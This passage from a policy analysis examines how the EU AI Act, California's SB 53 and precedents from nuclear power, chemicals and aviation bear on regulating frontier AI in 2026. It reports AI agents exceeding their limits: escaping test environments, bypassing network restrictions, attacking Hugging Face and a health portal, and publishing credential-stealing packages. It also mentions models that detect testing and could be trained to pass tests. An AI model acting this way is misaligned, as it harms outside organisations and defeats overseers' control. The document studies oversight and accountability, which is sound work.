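The 2026 record meets some of these conditions. Anthropic delayed Mythos without a scandal, and OpenAI gave up a release on its researchers' advice. But Anthropic was ahead when it waited, OpenAI was already under investigation, and outsiders learned the reasons for both decisions mostly from the companies. The withdrawn pledge counts heavily against voluntary commitments, because it was the only one that specified in advance when a company would have to stop.

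METR could provide a small test of Anthropic's commitments early in 2027. Anthropic has said it will start training its next model in January, after the security work is done. If METR reports that the work was unfinished and Anthropic then waits until March, with a competitor's new model already on sale, the delay will be much better evidence that Anthropic keeps its commitments than the original announcement was.

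## How binding rules have worked in AI and in other industries

A developer cannot drop a binding rule when it becomes burdensome, the way Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. But a rule makes models safer only if it changes what the company does, not only what it files. There is some early evidence on this from the European Union's AI Act, which has applied to the most capable models since August 2025, and California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. Nuclear power, chemicals and aviation provide decades of evidence.

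### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act's strictest rules for models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", versatile models near the frontier whose failures could do serious harm across the EU. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as one unless its developer successfully contests this. That threshold is a tenth of SB 53's.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test them with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect their models from theft and attack.

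Because these duties are broad, the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to write a code of practice describing one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, and Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

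The code demands more than SB 53, which only requires a company to describe its approach to each subject. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory to set out tiers of risk, justify which risks it considers acceptable, and describe the safeguards that each tier requires. The signatory must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier. It must fully assess a model before putting it on the market, and if the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. The company still decides which risks are acceptable, but it has to defend that decision to a regulator.

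### What the Commission has done with its powers

For the first year, the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking these duties. Its AI Office, which supervises the models, held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it still prefers these to formal action. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines, demand information and test a model itself. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it can ask a developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

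A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *Article 101* in the European Commission's edition. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. A company that expected to earn far more than the fine from a model in Europe might pay it and keep selling, though the Commission could presumably fine it again.

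The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

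In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The companies answered on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings in December or January, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission has not yet fined a developer or recalled a model under these rules.

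Four months is too short to expect a decision. The threat of a large fine is believable because the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under another law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Political pressure could weaken the threat, since President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the Act's duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The attack is therefore evidence that duties without sanctions are not enough. It is weaker evidence about whether duties with sanctions work, although another OpenAI agent bypassed its network restrictions on 20 September, seven weeks after the Commission gained enforcement powers.

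OpenAI and Anthropic may argue that the Act did not cover their tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, but Article 55 covers risks from development. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

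Another approach, according to Bloomberg's sources, is to treat the break-ins as evidence that the companies had poorly assessed the risks of their internal research. If the courts rejected both arguments, a developer could lose control of an unreleased model without breaking the Act.

### How one definition decides what a developer must report

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* examines whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. The answer depends on what counts as a "serious incident". Under the Act, such an incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

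- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

On a literal reading of EU law, OpenAI had no duty to report an attack on Hugging Face by about 700 of its agents. Nobody died, Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure, and nothing on the public record points to a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The only remaining ground for reporting is harm to property, which in this context seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

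The gap arose because lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not adapt it when they added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident. The code of practice does the same, but neither document binds a court.

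OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June break-in at an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks the uncertain definition may partly explain the difference.

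A report on the RubyGems incident could have alerted the AI Office weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI did not understand the significance of its agents' traffic until July. Because companies cannot report incidents they have not recognized, the Institute for Law & AI wants California to require companies to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to report them.

The AI Act covers only models on the EU market, which causes a similar difficulty. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, two days before the break-in. If only the internal model had taken part, OpenAI could have argued more easily that the duty to report did not apply.

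When the duty applies, the code requires signatories to make a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and to update it every four weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

### The first year of SB 53

Developers published the documents that SB 53 requires. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and OpenAI published its governance framework in May 2026.

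Anthropic kept its SB 53 compliance framework separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pledge to pause that the company dropped in February. SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping the pledge, but it would have been illegal to withdraw the pledge secretly if it had been in the compliance framework.

The first public accusation of a breach also came in February. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as High for cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring safeguards to keep such a model from acting on its own against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long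 periods.

The accusation shows a strength and a weakness of a law based on companies' own plans. Outsiders could compare a release with a published promise, but the company had written that promise and could benefit from its ambiguity. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known.

After the Hugging Face attack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information and had already notified the affected organizations (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). When Bonta sued in November, he relied on older laws instead of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. In its first year, SB 53 was therefore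 less useful against the year's best-known AI incident than laws written for ordinary businesses.

Governor Newsom has since ordered state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53, including a wider definition of reportable incidents. The Institute for Law & AI suggests basing the definition on events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack. Developers would then have to report such an event even if it caused no harm, without first judging whether it had "materially increased" the risk of catastrophe.

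The institute also points out that an SB 53 report needs only a "short and plain" description of what happened. The law does not allow the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or to warn other developers about a flaw they may share. A developer can limit what the state learns about its internal models by assessing them less thoroughly, because it has to submit summaries only of the assessments it makes. The institute proposes letting the office compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved and publish its findings.

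### Nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 began with a fault that left a valve stuck open, and operators misread the signs. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake without serious damage. A warning about the incident never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

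That December, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share such warnings. The political scientist Joseph Rees described how it worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Teams of specialists, some from other power companies, visited each plant regularly, and INPO graded it. The public did not see the grades, but INPO presented them once a year at a meeting of the companies' chief executives. A bad grade embarrassed an executive in front of colleagues and could raise the plant's insurance costs.

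Rees's title refers to the companies' motive. Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them, so each company had a reason to worry about the worst operator. They also share some of the costs of an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of other reactors must contribute if the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance.

Peer pressure was not always enough. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. With the plant closed, INPO told the owner's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's leaders soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly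 on the NRC, which knew less about how each plant worked but was the only one of the two that could close a plant.

Safety improved, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. But the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from INPO.

Even the combination could fail. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had considered ordering an earlier shutdown for inspection but let the plant run for several more weeks. Its inspector general later found that the cost to the owner had influenced the decision.

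### Chemicals

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. American chemical manufacturers responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management practices that every member of their trade association had to adopt. But in the 1990s, the association did not require outside checks on whether members followed the practices, and it did not expel companies that fell short.

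Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 factories at some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using emissions that federal law required factories to report. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every factory's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join.

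The study could not assign companies to the program at random, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result in 2013 with a different method. They estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the program.

In a companion study, the same two economists found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by about 69%. The contrast makes sense if companies protect themselves first, since an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on neighbors. If AI developers behaved the same way, an industry program might do well at preventing the theft of models, which harms the developer directly, but badly at preventing harm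 to outsiders.

### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei uses as a model for regulating AI, has strong powers and a good record. American airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. But the FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, and it lets the manufacturer's employees approve much of the work on its behalf.

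Boeing chose and paid the employees who approved work on the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down automatically, relying on a single sensor at a time. Boeing increased the software's power during development, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A 2020 report by the House transportation committee described an internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the respondents who approved work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

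The FAA could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash. That December, it estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a repair, and grounded it only after the second crash. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more say over which of a manufacturer's employees act on the agency's behalf, and created penalties for managers who interfere with those employees.

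Delegation does not always fail, since the FAA had used it for decades while flying became safer. But the crashes show what can happen when the regulator depends on the company for the facts as well as the labor. An AI regulator would risk the same mistake if developers could test one version of a model, change it, and release it without testing it again.

### Which conditions hold for AI

The table compares the three cases with AI in late 2026.

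| | Nuclear power after 1979 | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Boeing 737 MAX | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The NRC could close a plant and did | None for falling short | The FAA could ground the aircraft but waited for a second crash | Large EU fines and recalls, so far unused; small fines in California |
| Inspectors | INPO teams and federal staff | No outsiders required | Many were Boeing employees | Mostly evaluators whom developers choose |
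| Exposure to another company's accident | Very high | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Technical staff outside the company | Many | Few | Too few to check all of Boeing's work | Few |

Nuclear power companies had another advantage, which AI developers lack. Most had local monopolies, so a company that closed a plant for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival. They could share information about their failures freely because they were not competing. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers, and one may gain from the other's failures.

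An accident at one AI developer can affect the others. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records, and the Commission then questioned both companies. A much worse incident could lead governments to restrict every developer. Developers therefore share an interest in preventing accidents, but no industry body currently inspects them. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded in 2023, lets members exchange research and information about threats, but it does not grade or punish them.

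Finding technical staff may be the hardest problem. The experts who drafted the EU's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has hired experts from leading developers by recruiting fast and paying more than governments usually do. A later report by the policy group Pour Demain still found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

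The AI Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a scientific adviser from Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It is building its own secure environments for testing models. Such testing would partly address a complaint in an open letter that Uuk describes. In the letter, researchers, campaigners and members of the European Parliament argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations.

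### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can measure pressure, and environmental agencies emissions. Aviation engineers have to show that a failure that could destroy an aircraft is extremely unlikely, which usually means a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the chance that a model will help start an epidemic or escape its developer's control.

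A model can also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Rost argues that inspectors cannot solve this problem by demanding more disclosure, because even with full access to a model's internal numbers and training records, they could not tell how it will behave. He rates the Food and Drug Administration's accountability for medical AI as strong, but most of the devices the agency has authorized are narrow systems that its reviewers can still assess. He reports that the agency had not authorized any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images.

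This is a serious objection to licensing models by test score, especially since a developer might train its model to pass the test without making it safer. The objection is weaker against rules on a company's conduct. An inspector does not need a mature science of AI to check the ordinary controls that failed in the summer of 2026: whether a test environment is cut off from the internet, whether staff investigated a warning, and whether the version on sale is the one the company tested.

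INPO also began this way. It could check whether operators knew their procedures and whether managers acted on earlier failures, even though it could not calculate exactly how likely each plant was to melt down. AI regulators could start with similar checks and add limits on capabilities as the tests improve.

### Evidence to look for by the end of 2028

King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care because a law required members and non-members to report the same types of emissions. No comparable record exists for AI developers. If California and the EU adopted similar definitions of an incident, researchers could compare companies that signed the EU's code with those that did not, or compare incidents before and after the Commission's first fine. With so few developers, a single accident could still distort the results.

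The number of reported incidents would be a poor measure at first, because it might rise as companies looked harder for problems. Researchers would learn more from how long after an incident the developer reported it, and how often a victim or journalist discovered it first. They could also conclude that reporting wasn't working if several developers lost control of models through a flaw that a regulator had already described to them.

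The case for binding rules would be stronger if the AI Office found a fault that a developer had missed, required a fix, and confirmed with its own tests that the fix worked. Illinois could provide similar evidence from 2028, when its annual audits begin. An auditor's finding that led a company to delay a model or replace a failing control would be much stronger evidence than published frameworks.

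Three outcomes would count against these rules. The Commission's investigations might end only in fines for late documents while AI agents kept breaking into other companies' systems. Developers might rewrite their frameworks in vaguer language to avoid accusations like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. Or a company with clean audits might cause a major accident through a fault that the auditors had never been asked to examine, and lawmakers would then have to decide whether to widen the audits or give someone the power to stop the model.
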